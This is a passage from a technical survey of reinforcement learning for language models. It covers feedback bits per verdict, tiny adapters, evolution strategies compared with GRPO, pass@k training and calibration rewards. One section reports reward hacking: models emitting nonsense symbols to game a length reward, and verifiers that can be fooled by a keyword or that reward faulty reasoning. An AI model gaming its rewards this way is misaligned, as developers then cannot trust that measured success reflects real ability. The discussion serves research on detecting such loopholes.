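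The model must also write a whole response to receive each verdict. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares the information gained per token with the roughly 3 bits that ordinary training on text provides. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives its verdict, so it gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a response takes a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour or two. Reinforcement learning would then provide roughly a millionth as much information as ordinary training for the same computation.

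Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has worked well despite this. He suggests that it teaches narrow skills in great depth, and predicts that models will gain less general ability from it than they did from text. He also notes that his figures are upper limits and that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, but the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters.

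Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning uses computation inefficiently. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published results that matching the gain from 100 times more computation when a model answers takes 10,000 times more training computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data behind this estimate thin. Even a firm estimate would not show that the inefficiency was caused by too few bits of feedback per response.

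### Why a few bits can be enough

The bits in a verdict are about success at the task, which the developer wants to improve. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that this makes them easier to use than the far more numerous bits in a demonstration. A written solution mixes the relevant reasoning with the author's phrasing, layout and choice of symbols, and training a model to imitate it does not separate the two. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to success are correlated with good verdicts, so their effects add up over many responses. Irrelevant features appear in right and wrong responses alike, so their effects tend to cancel.

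A few bits can also have a large effect if the model already has the skill. Choosing the best of 16 familiar approaches takes only 4 bits, however much knowledge each approach draws on. Shao and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by putting a sentence about Python at the start of each response. The sentence contains no mathematics, but it helped because the model already did better when it reasoned in code.

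Tan and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the model lacks the information it needs. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a small adapter, on 2,000 questions. Most had their answers in the prompt, but a few asked for a user's secret code, a random two-digit number that the prompt did not contain. Each code was one of 100 possibilities, or 6.6 bits of information. The model stored 92% of the secret bits when it was trained to imitate the correct answers, but none when it was trained using GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right code and 0 otherwise.

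The verdicts did contain the information needed to learn the codes. Some questions appeared 64 times in the training data, and over three passes the GRPO model made 1,536 guesses at each of their codes. Up to 10 of the guesses at a code were right. One correct guess is enough to identify a code, and a learner that tried every number in turn would need at most 100 guesses. Yet the code that the model guessed correctly 10 times became only about 1.4 times as probable. Policy gradients can therefore use far less information than the verdicts contain. Part of the gap may be due to GRPO's learning rate, which was a tenth of the rate for imitation.

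The model stored more information with GRPO when it could already produce the answers. On three-digit addition, where the model started at 77% accuracy, imitation and GRPO both raised it to about 94% or higher. Tan and colleagues estimate that the model stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples with GRPO and about 193 with imitation. A rewarded response contains the complete answer, so when the model often writes the correct answer, training can reinforce it many times.

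### Training with thirteen parameters or fewer

Morris and colleagues shrank the adapter far below rank 1. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds a fixed set of random changes from the strongest patterns in the model's weight matrices and trains only the strength of each change. With 13 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K. The paper gives two starting scores, 76% and 88.2%, so the gain may be 15 points or only about 3. The result is clearer on harder problems. After training on MATH, the average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% after full training.

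The adapter's 13 parameters, at 16 bits each, hold 208 bits. The GSM8K run gave the model 90,000 verdicts (7,500 problems, four responses each, three passes through the data), which could convey at most 90,000 bits. The adapter can't have kept more than a small fraction of that. This agrees with the claim that reinforcement learning needs little capacity, but the 90,000-bit limit doesn't explain why 208 bits would be enough. It implies only that an adapter with room for 90,000 bits is large enough.

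In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) reduced the amount of feedback as well. They trained between one and four parameters by Bayesian optimisation, which tries a setting, records its score and uses a statistical model of all the scores so far to choose the next setting. Each score was the number of right answers to 256 problems, which can convey at most about 8 bits. On average across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this method overtook GRPO's final accuracy after eight scores, or about 2,000 responses. Those scores carry at most about 64 bits in total, while GRPO received about 101,000 verdicts.

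The gains were small, however. Bayesian optimisation raised the score by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH-500, compared with 1.1 and 1.0 for GRPO. The test conditions also favoured Bayesian optimisation, because the models always chose the most probable next token, as they had during its training, whereas GRPO has to train on random samples. With eight parameters the advantage of Bayesian optimisation faded, and with 64 or more GRPO did better. Still, the comparison shows that a method that receives a thousand times as many bits as another does not necessarily improve a model more.

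How much a model learns from right-or-wrong verdicts depends heavily on the starting model. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and that Llama models barely improved with fewer than five. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones to come close to the result of full training. Kulkarni and colleagues found that GRPO with four parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 6.9 points, while models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families gained at most 1.9 points with four or fewer. Since the number of verdicts can't explain these differences, they probably come from skills learned in earlier training, though the models differ in other ways too.

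In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems with one recipe and eight adapter ranks. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 73.1% at rank 64, 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. If only capacity mattered, the extra capacity at high ranks would have neither helped nor hurt. Kazakov and Javat attribute the collapse to the way training changes large adapters, since the failed runs concentrated their changes in a few directions. On the same problems, the best LoRA run with Llama-3.1-8B reached only 2.7%. Verdicts carry little information at success rates that low, and the model may also lack the skill, so either could explain the result.

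The best evidence for the information argument comes from comparing verdicts with demonstrations. Training an adapter with only 13 parameters, Morris and colleagues got 91% on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and 83% with imitation of written solutions. They conclude that imitation does worse because the tiny adapter has to absorb too many irrelevant bits. But the two methods also differ in whose text the model learns from, which is its own in reinforcement learning and other people's in imitation.

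Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, kept the model's own responses but increased the feedback on them. A stronger model, itself trained on verdicts, gave feedback on every token written by the model with the smaller adapter. In mathematics, this produced rewards about 10% higher than verdicts alone did in the same number of steps. Because a tiny adapter can benefit from much denser feedback, the number of bits in a demonstration is unlikely to be the whole reason imitation did badly. The resulting adapters kept 84% to 97% of ordinary LoRA's performance in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, although all of them used one base model, Qwen3.5-4B.

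A tiny adapter also has little room to memorise its training questions, which lets Zhu, Alur and Kang prove a guarantee about new ones. For an adapter that compresses to C bits after training on m questions, accuracy on new questions of the same kind is very likely to fall short of training accuracy by no more than roughly

√(C ln 2 / 2m)

This bound is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 bits and 450,000 questions. With the 6 million bits of a full rank-1 adapter, it exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

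Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly brings out skills that the model already has. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained only a list of numbers to add at each layer, and matched full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics tests. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained adapters to copy models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Adapters with less than 0.5% of the model's parameters matched the originals' accuracy, so a small change to the model is enough to produce the whole improvement. Reinforcement learning might still add new skills in longer runs or on other tasks.

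Training by majority vote is the extreme case, because it uses no outside information about correctness. The model's own responses determine the votes, so once the responses exist, the votes add zero bits. *Label-free steering* (2026) still raised MATH-500 scores with majority votes while training only the numbers added at each layer, though it trained and tested on the same 500 problems. In the comparison by Wilson and colleagues, correct verdicts produced a better model than majority votes, so outside information still helps.

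## Training a model from aggregate scores alone: evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train a model by making several slightly different copies of it, giving each copy one score, and moving the model's parameters toward those of the higher-scoring copies. The method doesn't need a verdict on any single response. It dates from the 1970s, but for decades researchers applied it only to neural networks with a few million parameters at most. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used it to train language models with billions of parameters, updating all of them.

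### One update, step by step

Let θ be the list of all the model's parameters. One update has five steps:

1. Draw N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, each as long as θ. The numbers come from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Make N copies of the model, the i-th with parameters θ + σεᵢ. The small number σ sets the size of the noise.
3. Let each copy answer a set of problems, and average its rewards into one score, Sᵢ.
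4. Standardise the scores: zᵢ = (Sᵢ − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores).
5. Change the model's parameters to θ + (α/N)(z₁ε₁ + z₂ε₂ + … + z_Nε_N), where α sets the size of the step.

Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies, σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and 200 problems in their main experiment. The copies always chose the most probable next token, so their scores differed only because their parameters differed.

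A model with just two parameters, 2.00 and 1.00, can serve as an example. Let σ be 0.1 and α be 0.05, and let three copies answer ten problems each:

| Copy | Noise | Parameters of the copy | Right out of ten | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, −0.5) | (2.10, 0.95) | 7 | +1.22 |
| 2 | (0.2, 1.4) | (2.02, 1.14) | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.7) | (1.94, 1.07) | 1 | −1.22 |

The average score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.245. The change in the parameters is

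(0.05/3) × [1.22 × (1.0, −0.5) + 0 × (0.2, 1.4) − 1.22 × (−0.6, 0.7)] ≈ (0.033, −0.024)

which gives new parameters of about (2.033, 0.976). The model moves towards the noise in copy 1 and away from the noise in copy 3. Copy 2 has no effect because its score was exactly average. The program then discards all three copies and draws new noise for the next update.

The method needs little more memory than running the model, because it never computes a gradient and doesn't have to store the noise. A computer can regenerate the same random numbers from a short starting number called a seed, so processors that share the work exchange only seeds and scores.

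### Why one score per copy is enough

Ten separate verdicts on copy 1 would have led to exactly the same update. All ten responses came from a model with the same noise, so each verdict would multiply the same list of numbers:

(1/10)(r₁ε₁ + r₂ε₁ + … + r₁₀ε₁) = S₁ε₁

Evolution strategies give credit to a whole copy of the model, and every copy has its own score, so if a copy gets seven of ten answers right, it makes no difference which seven. In a policy gradient, each response has its own gradient, and an average score doesn't show which of those gradients to credit.

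The update also points in a useful direction on average. If σ is small, the score of a copy is close to

S(θ + σε) ≈ S(θ) + σ(∇S · ε)

where ∇S is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Multiply both sides by ε and average over all possible noise. The first term on the right disappears because ε averages to zero. The second becomes σ∇S, because the numbers in ε are independent and each has a variance of 1. If σ is larger, the same procedure follows the gradient of the average score over a cloud of models around θ. Standardising the scores mainly affects the length of the step. It still matters in practice: Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, got higher training rewards with standardised scores than with raw ones.

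This argument also holds when the score isn't an average of verdicts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to optimize a score that depends on how two of a model's outputs relate to each other. The next section covers this kind of goal.

### The Countdown results

Qiu and colleagues tested the method mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target by combining given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The reward was mostly for a correct expression, with a small part for using the requested format. Training ran for 500 updates, or 3 million responses, and the reinforcement learning runs had the same number. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 new puzzles that each model solved:

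| Model | Before training | GRPO, groups of 30 | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 52.8 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 38.8 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

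Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution strategies settings for all seven models. For the GRPO column, they tried two learning rates and two strengths of a penalty for drifting from the original model, and kept the best of the four combinations for each model. A later version of the paper added GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs from VERL, a widely used training library, at default settings. These runs cut the lead of evolution strategies from 28 points to 17 on the 3B model and from 14 to 9 on the 7B model. For the smallest model, switching to VERL's version of GRPO raised the result from 0.5% to 13.0%, so the comparison depends heavily on the quality of the implementation.

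The result is surprising given how little feedback the method uses. If each answer is marked only right or wrong, a score on 200 problems carries at most 7.7 bits of information. Each update uses 30 of these scores, which together carry at most 230 bits, while the 6,000 individual verdicts they summarise could carry up to 6,000 bits.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models with Countdown and three mathematics tests. They used Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution strategies, VERL's implementation of GRPO, and 200 training problems per task. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, usually by about four points or less.

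The exception was Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, where GRPO reached 37.6% and evolution strategies 15.2%. Qiu and colleagues got at most 14.9% from reinforcement learning on that model, so their baseline was far below what GRPO can achieve. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO reached 56.4% and evolution strategies 53.0%. Both results are much higher than in the original paper, partly because Abdi and colleagues put the puzzles in the model's usual chat format. They also report the highest accuracy during training, which can be higher than the accuracy at the end.

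Hoy and colleagues found the opposite ranking on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, after trying several settings for both methods:

| | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 updates | Evolution strategies, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
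| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| Responses generated per task | – | about 40,000 | 600,000 | 1,800,000 |

Evolution strategies required more computation than GRPO, as the last row shows. They generated 15 times as many responses in the shorter runs and 45 times as many in the longer ones. Hoy and colleagues estimate that they used only about 3.7 and 11 times as much computation, because they skip the computationally intensive step of calculating gradients.

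GRPO's batches here held about 500 responses, so a policy gradient that received only the average score of each batch would need roughly 500 times as many responses for the same precision. Even a factor of 45 is modest by comparison. Evolution strategies avoid most of the increase by changing the parameters instead of the responses.

Ba and colleagues compared the methods at equal computation, with 32 copies for evolution strategies and eight responses per prompt for GRPO. They measured how often a single attempt was right, and how often at least one of 32 attempts was right. They trained the first three models in the table on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks. They trained and tested the fourth on harder mathematics. All figures are average percentages:

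| Model | One attempt: before | GRPO | Evolution strategies | 32 attempts: before | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO was better at single attempts for every model, and evolution strategies were better over 32 attempts. Evolution strategies made Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse at single attempts than it was before training. When Ba and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with evolution strategies for the first half of training and GRPO for the second, it kept most of both advantages, scoring 52.3% on single attempts and 79.2% over 32.

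Ba and colleagues attribute the advantage over many attempts to variety among the copies. Suppose one copy solves a problem with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. If each tries once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. A single model with a success rate of 0.5 that tries twice has a chance of only 0.75. However, training ends with one model, so their proof that the final model improves over many attempts assumes that it preserves enough of the copies' advantage.

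Some larger runs lack a direct comparison. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that they converted into grids of numbers, and raised its accuracy from 0.2% to 29.5%, but they did not train the same model with GRPO. On small Sudoku puzzles, a 3B model improved from 2.5% to 69.5% after 2,500 updates, each of which scored 32 copies of the model on 800 puzzles, for a total of 64 million responses. In mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to about the level of published reinforcement learning models, but they chose which versions to report partly by how those versions scored on the test questions. That model's scores should also be read with caution for the reasons covered earlier, including its probable exposure to MATH-500.

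### Searching billions of dimensions with thirty numbers

With 30 copies, each update combines only 30 directions in a space with billions of dimensions. Earlier work used 10,000 copies or more for models a thousand times smaller. Before these experiments, most researchers expected that training a language model this way would take far too many copies.

Hoy and colleagues' analysis shows why so few can be enough. Let s be the share of the variation in the copies' scores that comes from the slope of the score, as opposed to other differences between them. While the slope stays roughly constant, T updates move the model a distance of about αT√s in the direction that improves the score fastest. Random error along that same direction is about α√(T/N). The ratio of progress to error is therefore

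√(TNs)

With 30 copies, 100 updates and s = 0.01, progress is about 5.5 times the error. The number of parameters does not appear in this ratio, although it can affect s.

The number of parameters does affect how far the model drifts in all the other directions. If the score were completely flat, the parameters would follow a random walk, and after T updates of a model with d parameters the expected squared distance from the start would be

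α²Td/N

For Hoy and colleagues' model, which has about 4 billion parameters, this predicts a distance of 87 after 100 updates. The measured distance after training on Countdown was 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. According to the same theory, nearly all of each update is noise, and less than one part in 100 million of its squared length lies in the direction that improves the score fastest.

The method can work only if each test copy still answers well enough for its score to be informative, even though this noise moves it a distance of about σ√d from the model, which is 95 with Hoy and colleagues' settings. A pretrained model evidently tolerates random changes of that size, so moving its parameters in most directions must hardly affect the score.

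A test of intermediate models supports this view. Evolution strategies and GRPO changed the model's parameters in almost perpendicular directions. Yet when Hoy and colleagues mixed the two trained models' parameters in different proportions, accuracy on the four tasks never collapsed. The two models differ mainly in directions that have little effect on these tasks. The success of very small adapters, described in the previous section, also suggests that improving a model requires changing its parameters in only a few directions.

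*Neural Thickets* (2026) offers the related explanation that many models with weights close to those of a large pretrained model are better than it at particular tasks. It tests this by making many copies of a model, adding random noise to each copy's weights, keeping the copies with the best scores and having them vote on each answer. This method uses the scores only to select copies, without repeated updates, and it was competitive with GRPO and evolution strategies on large models. With small models, good copies were too rare to find by chance.

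If good copies are common around large models, larger models should need fewer copies per update. Ba and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on GSM8K with 8 to 64 copies per update. After 300 updates, training reward was lower with 16 copies than with 64 by 3.5 points for the 0.5B model, 0.5 points for the 1.5B model and 0.3 points for the 3B model. With 8 copies, the smallest model's reward fell between updates 100 and 300. The trend fits the explanation, but the larger models were already getting more than 80% of the available reward, so additional copies could improve their results less.

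### Drift and forgetting

Directions that are flat for the trained task may still matter for other tasks. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. With evolution strategies, the Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best level. GRPO, with a mild penalty for drifting from the original model, did not cause this decline. The random walk explains the timing, since it keeps moving the model away from the original after the Countdown score has stopped rising.

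Hoy and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO and trained their model on four tasks in turn. With evolution strategies, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while with GRPO it rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. Forgetting was much greater in a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, when it was trained with evolution strategies. Its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% during training on the next three tasks, while with GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. That comparison used a single run of each method.

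Ba and colleagues argue that large drift need not cause forgetting. In their experiments, evolution strategies moved the parameters more than 40 times as far as GRPO did. But when they tested the GSM8K-trained models on five other tasks, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts went up with evolution strategies and down with GRPO. They also undid the smaller parameter changes, and accuracy on the trained task dropped noticeably only after they had undone a large share of them. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting on only 200 training problems.

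This disagreement depends partly on the choice of measure. In Ba and colleagues' own single-attempt results, GRPO averages 0.7 to 1.4 points higher than evolution strategies on the same five tasks, for all three models. Evolution strategies still caused no serious forgetting in those experiments, so forgetting doesn't depend only on the size of the drift. Stopping once the score levels off is a simple precaution. Doubling the number of copies halves the squared distance for the same number of updates, but takes twice the computation.

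### Whether a score for a whole model is harder to hack

Qiu and colleagues argue that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. To test this, they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward depended only on how the length of a response compared with the length of the shortest correct answer. There were only two training questions: the sum of 3 and 5, and whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. For the sum, any single character would earn the same reward as the correct answer, 8.

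Some GRPO runs with little or no penalty for drifting from the original model produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies produced none and earned similar rewards, which varied much less between runs. A stronger penalty also prevented the nonsense in GRPO, but finding the right strength required a search.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. In reinforcement learning, the model picks each token partly at random, so it can produce a nonsense symbol that happens to earn a high reward, and training then makes that symbol more probable. The copies in evolution strategies always choose their most probable token, which makes this rarer. Evolution strategies also improve the average score of many models with slightly different parameters, so a trick that works only for one exact set of parameters raises that average little.

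Neither reason depends on combining many verdicts into one score. Each score in this experiment covered only two questions, and the reward measured length. The result is evidence about adding noise to parameters in one artificial task, not about aggregate scores in general.

A trick that nearby models can share gets no such protection. Suppose a copy solves a share p of the problems, and the verifier accepts a fraction f of its wrong responses. If the verifier makes no other errors, the copy's expected score is

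S = p + f(1 − p)

Noise can raise this score by helping the copy solve more problems or by making the verifier accept more of its wrong responses. With p = 0.4, raising f from 0 to 0.2 lifts the score from 0.40 to 0.52. This is the same increase as solving another 12% of the problems would give, so the update reinforces both changes equally.

The verifier described earlier that accepted any response containing the word "python" has a loophole of this kind, because many nearby models could learn to write one word. Less obvious errors can be rewarded too. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5 Math 7B ES*, the description of a model trained with evolution strategies, warns that the reward checked only outcomes, so training also rewarded correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Training models with both methods against a verifier with a known, easily learnt loophole would test the claim much better than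 the length experiment does. Developers who use evolution strategies can keep the individual responses and verdicts to look for such loopholes, even though the update needs only the scores.

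## Goals that only a set of responses can meet

The scores in the earlier sections were mostly averages of verdicts, so a model could raise them by making each response more likely to be right. Other goals depend on how several responses relate to each other, so a verdict on one response can't show whether a model meets them. For example, a developer may want a model to give varied responses, to state a confidence that matches its accuracy, or to succeed in at least one of k attempts at each problem.

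Eight identical copies of a correct solution to the cube problem get the same verdicts as eight different correct solutions. Counting the different methods among the eight distinguishes the two cases, because it compares the responses with each other. Training on verdicts does not reward variety, since a model that always repeats one correct response earns the highest possible average reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training on average reward can in practice concentrate much of a model's probability on single outputs.

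Checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy also takes many responses. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, it is well calibrated when about 80 of them are right. A verdict on one answer can't show whether the model is well calibrated, because even a well-calibrated model will get some of those answers wrong.

Success within k attempts means that at least one of k responses solves the problem. A verdict on one response doesn't show whether another has already solved it, and neither does average accuracy. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same average accuracy as one that always solves the first problem and never the second. With eight attempts at each problem, the first model will almost certainly solve both, while the second model will solve only one.

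### Success within k attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's overall pass@k is the average of this over all problems. By the chain rule, its gradient is the average of

k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

where ∇p is the gradient of the success rate on that problem. Ordinary training gives every problem's ∇p a weight of 1. For k = 8 the weights are very different:

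| Success rate of one attempt | Success within 8 attempts | Weight of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | 90.0% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 99.9997% | 0.0001 |

A problem the model solves 10% of the time counts about 37,000 times as much as one it solves 80% of the time. Training therefore shifts toward hard problems, and those that eight attempts would solve anyway have almost no effect on it.

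To train for this goal with a policy gradient, a developer has to turn it back into a number for each response. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, do this by looking at every group of k responses that one could pick from a larger sample. The cube problem has eight responses, two of them right. With k = 4, there are 70 ways to pick four of the eight. Each response gets 1/70 for every group of four that includes it and contains at least one right response:

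- A right response belongs to 35 groups, all of them successful, so it gets 35/70 = 0.5.
- A wrong response also belongs to 35 groups, but 10 of them contain only wrong responses, so it gets 25/70 ≈ 0.36.

For n responses of which c are right, a right response gets k/n and a wrong one gets

(k/n) × [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Walder and Karkhanis prove that a policy gradient with these numbers follows the gradient of pass@k on average.

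In their experiments they reduce the noise by subtracting from each group's result the result it would have had without the response. A response then earns credit only for groups in which it is the only right one. In the cube problem, each right response gets 20/70 ≈ 0.29 and each wrong one gets 0. If six of the eight were right, every group of four would contain at least two right responses, so all the credits would be zero. With right-or-wrong verdicts these credits are never negative, so their average is usually above zero. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a version whose average is zero, to make training more stable.

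Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B, a model from Google, and Llama3.1-8B with 16 responses per problem. The table compares ordinary training (k = 1) with training for success in eight attempts, on questions that the models did not see in training. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs:

| Task and model | One attempt: k = 1 | One attempt: k = 8 | 16 attempts: k = 1 | 16 attempts: k = 8 |
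|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| MATH, Llama | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Programming, Gemma | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Programming, Llama | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1, Gemma | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| ARC-AGI-1, Llama | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

In mathematics and programming, training for eight attempts (k = 8) improved success over 16 attempts but made single attempts slightly worse. On an easy public subset of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where ordinary training (k = 1) had stalled, training with k = 8 improved both measures by a wide margin. Over the whole of training, Gemma solved 84% of the training puzzles at least once with k = 8, compared with only 12% with k = 1. Walder and Karkhanis think the larger k helped the model explore. In their mathematics runs, it also kept the responses more varied.

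This variety is a side effect of training on pass@k. On a single problem, pass@k is highest when p is 1, even if the model always writes the same solution. This training preserves variety because it stops reinforcing solutions to a problem once the model solves it fairly often.

Developers can also change k during training. Walder and Karkhanis used k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 afterwards. Compared with ordinary training, this improved the model's results over several attempts without worsening its results on a single attempt.

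### Why single attempts can get worse

Training for pass@8 can reduce success on single attempts even though the two goals agree on any one problem. For each problem, the gradient of pass@k is ∇p, the gradient of the chance of success in one attempt, times a nonnegative number. A small step that raises the chance of success in eight attempts therefore also raises it in one. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trace the conflict to the parameters that all problems share. A change that helps with a hard problem can harm performance on easier ones. Training for pass@8 gives almost no weight to that harm, whereas ordinary training weights both effects equally.

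They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs of 500 steps and tested it on MATH-500. Success within eight attempts rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while success in one attempt fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the gradients of the two goals went from 0.03 to −0.25, so by the end a small update along one goal's gradient worked against the other goal. This fits the explanation well, but the experiment didn't include a run with ordinary rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in single-attempt success came from the choice of goal.

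Barakat and colleagues also looked for the conflict in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 86 problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time and 464 that it solved more than 85% of the time. Updates for the hard problems tended to lower average accuracy, and with the weights for pass@k, they outweighed the updates for the easy problems. The test left out the problems in between, which makes such a conflict easier to find, so it can't show how common the conflict is.

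### Attempts that build on earlier ones

The formula for pass@k assumes independent attempts, but a model can also try again after learning that it failed. In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) study a model that gets up to K attempts. The model can see its earlier attempts, and after each one a verifier reports only whether it was right. The run ends at the first success, and the goal is to succeed by attempt K.

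The simplest training method gives every attempt in a run the final result of that run. It is correct on average but noisy, because a wrong first attempt gets full credit whenever the second succeeds. Giving each attempt its own verdict seems better, but it biases the gradient. With two attempts that succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance of success is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. If p₂ doesn't depend on what the first attempt contained, the gradient is

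(1 − p₂)∇p₁ + (1 − p₁)∇p₂

Separate verdicts instead give, on average,

∇p₁ + (1 − p₁)∇p₂

The second term is correct because only a share 1 − p₁ of runs reach a second attempt. The first term is too large because it leaves out the chance that the second attempt would have succeeded if the first had failed. If p₂ = 0.8, the first attempt should have a weight of 0.2 but gets 1.

Ildiz and colleagues correct this by multiplying the credit for each attempt by the estimated probability that all later attempts would fail. With two attempts, the first gets a weight of 1 − p₂, where p₂ is the second attempt's estimated chance of success, and the second gets a weight of 1. They estimate the success rates of later attempts from other runs on the same problem and prove that the resulting gradient is unbiased.

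The proof assumes that an attempt depends on the problem and on how many attempts came before, but not on what those attempts contained. This rules out learning from a particular mistake, which is the main reason to show the model its earlier attempts. In the experiments, Ildiz and colleagues also divide the credits by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, a step the proof leaves out. The case for the method in realistic settings therefore rests on the experiments.

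They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MATH and on finding paths through mazes drawn in text. On MATH, the calibrated weights gave the highest success rate within two attempts, followed by separate verdicts and then the shared final result. The gain came mainly from second attempts that corrected a failed first one. Separate verdicts emphasized the first attempt more and needed the fewest attempts per problem, so they may suit a developer who cares more about saving compute. On the smallest mazes, all three methods ended close to 100%, and the calibrated weights only got there sooner. Most of these comparisons, including the one on MATH, used a single run of each method.

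An artificial task shows what feedback between attempts can add. The model had to find the shortest path through a chain of states, where one of two states near the end was a trap, chosen at random in each run. Two independent guesses avoid the trap at least once 75% of the time, whereas a model that switches to the other state after a failure can always succeed. During training, the success rate levelled off near 75% for a while, and it rose past that level sooner with the calibrated weights than with the other methods. Separate verdicts gave the worst results on this task, below even the shared final result.

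### Confidence that matches accuracy

Calibration is a property of many responses, but a developer can still train for it with a reward for each one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With r as the verdict, 1 or 0, the reward is

r − (q − r)²

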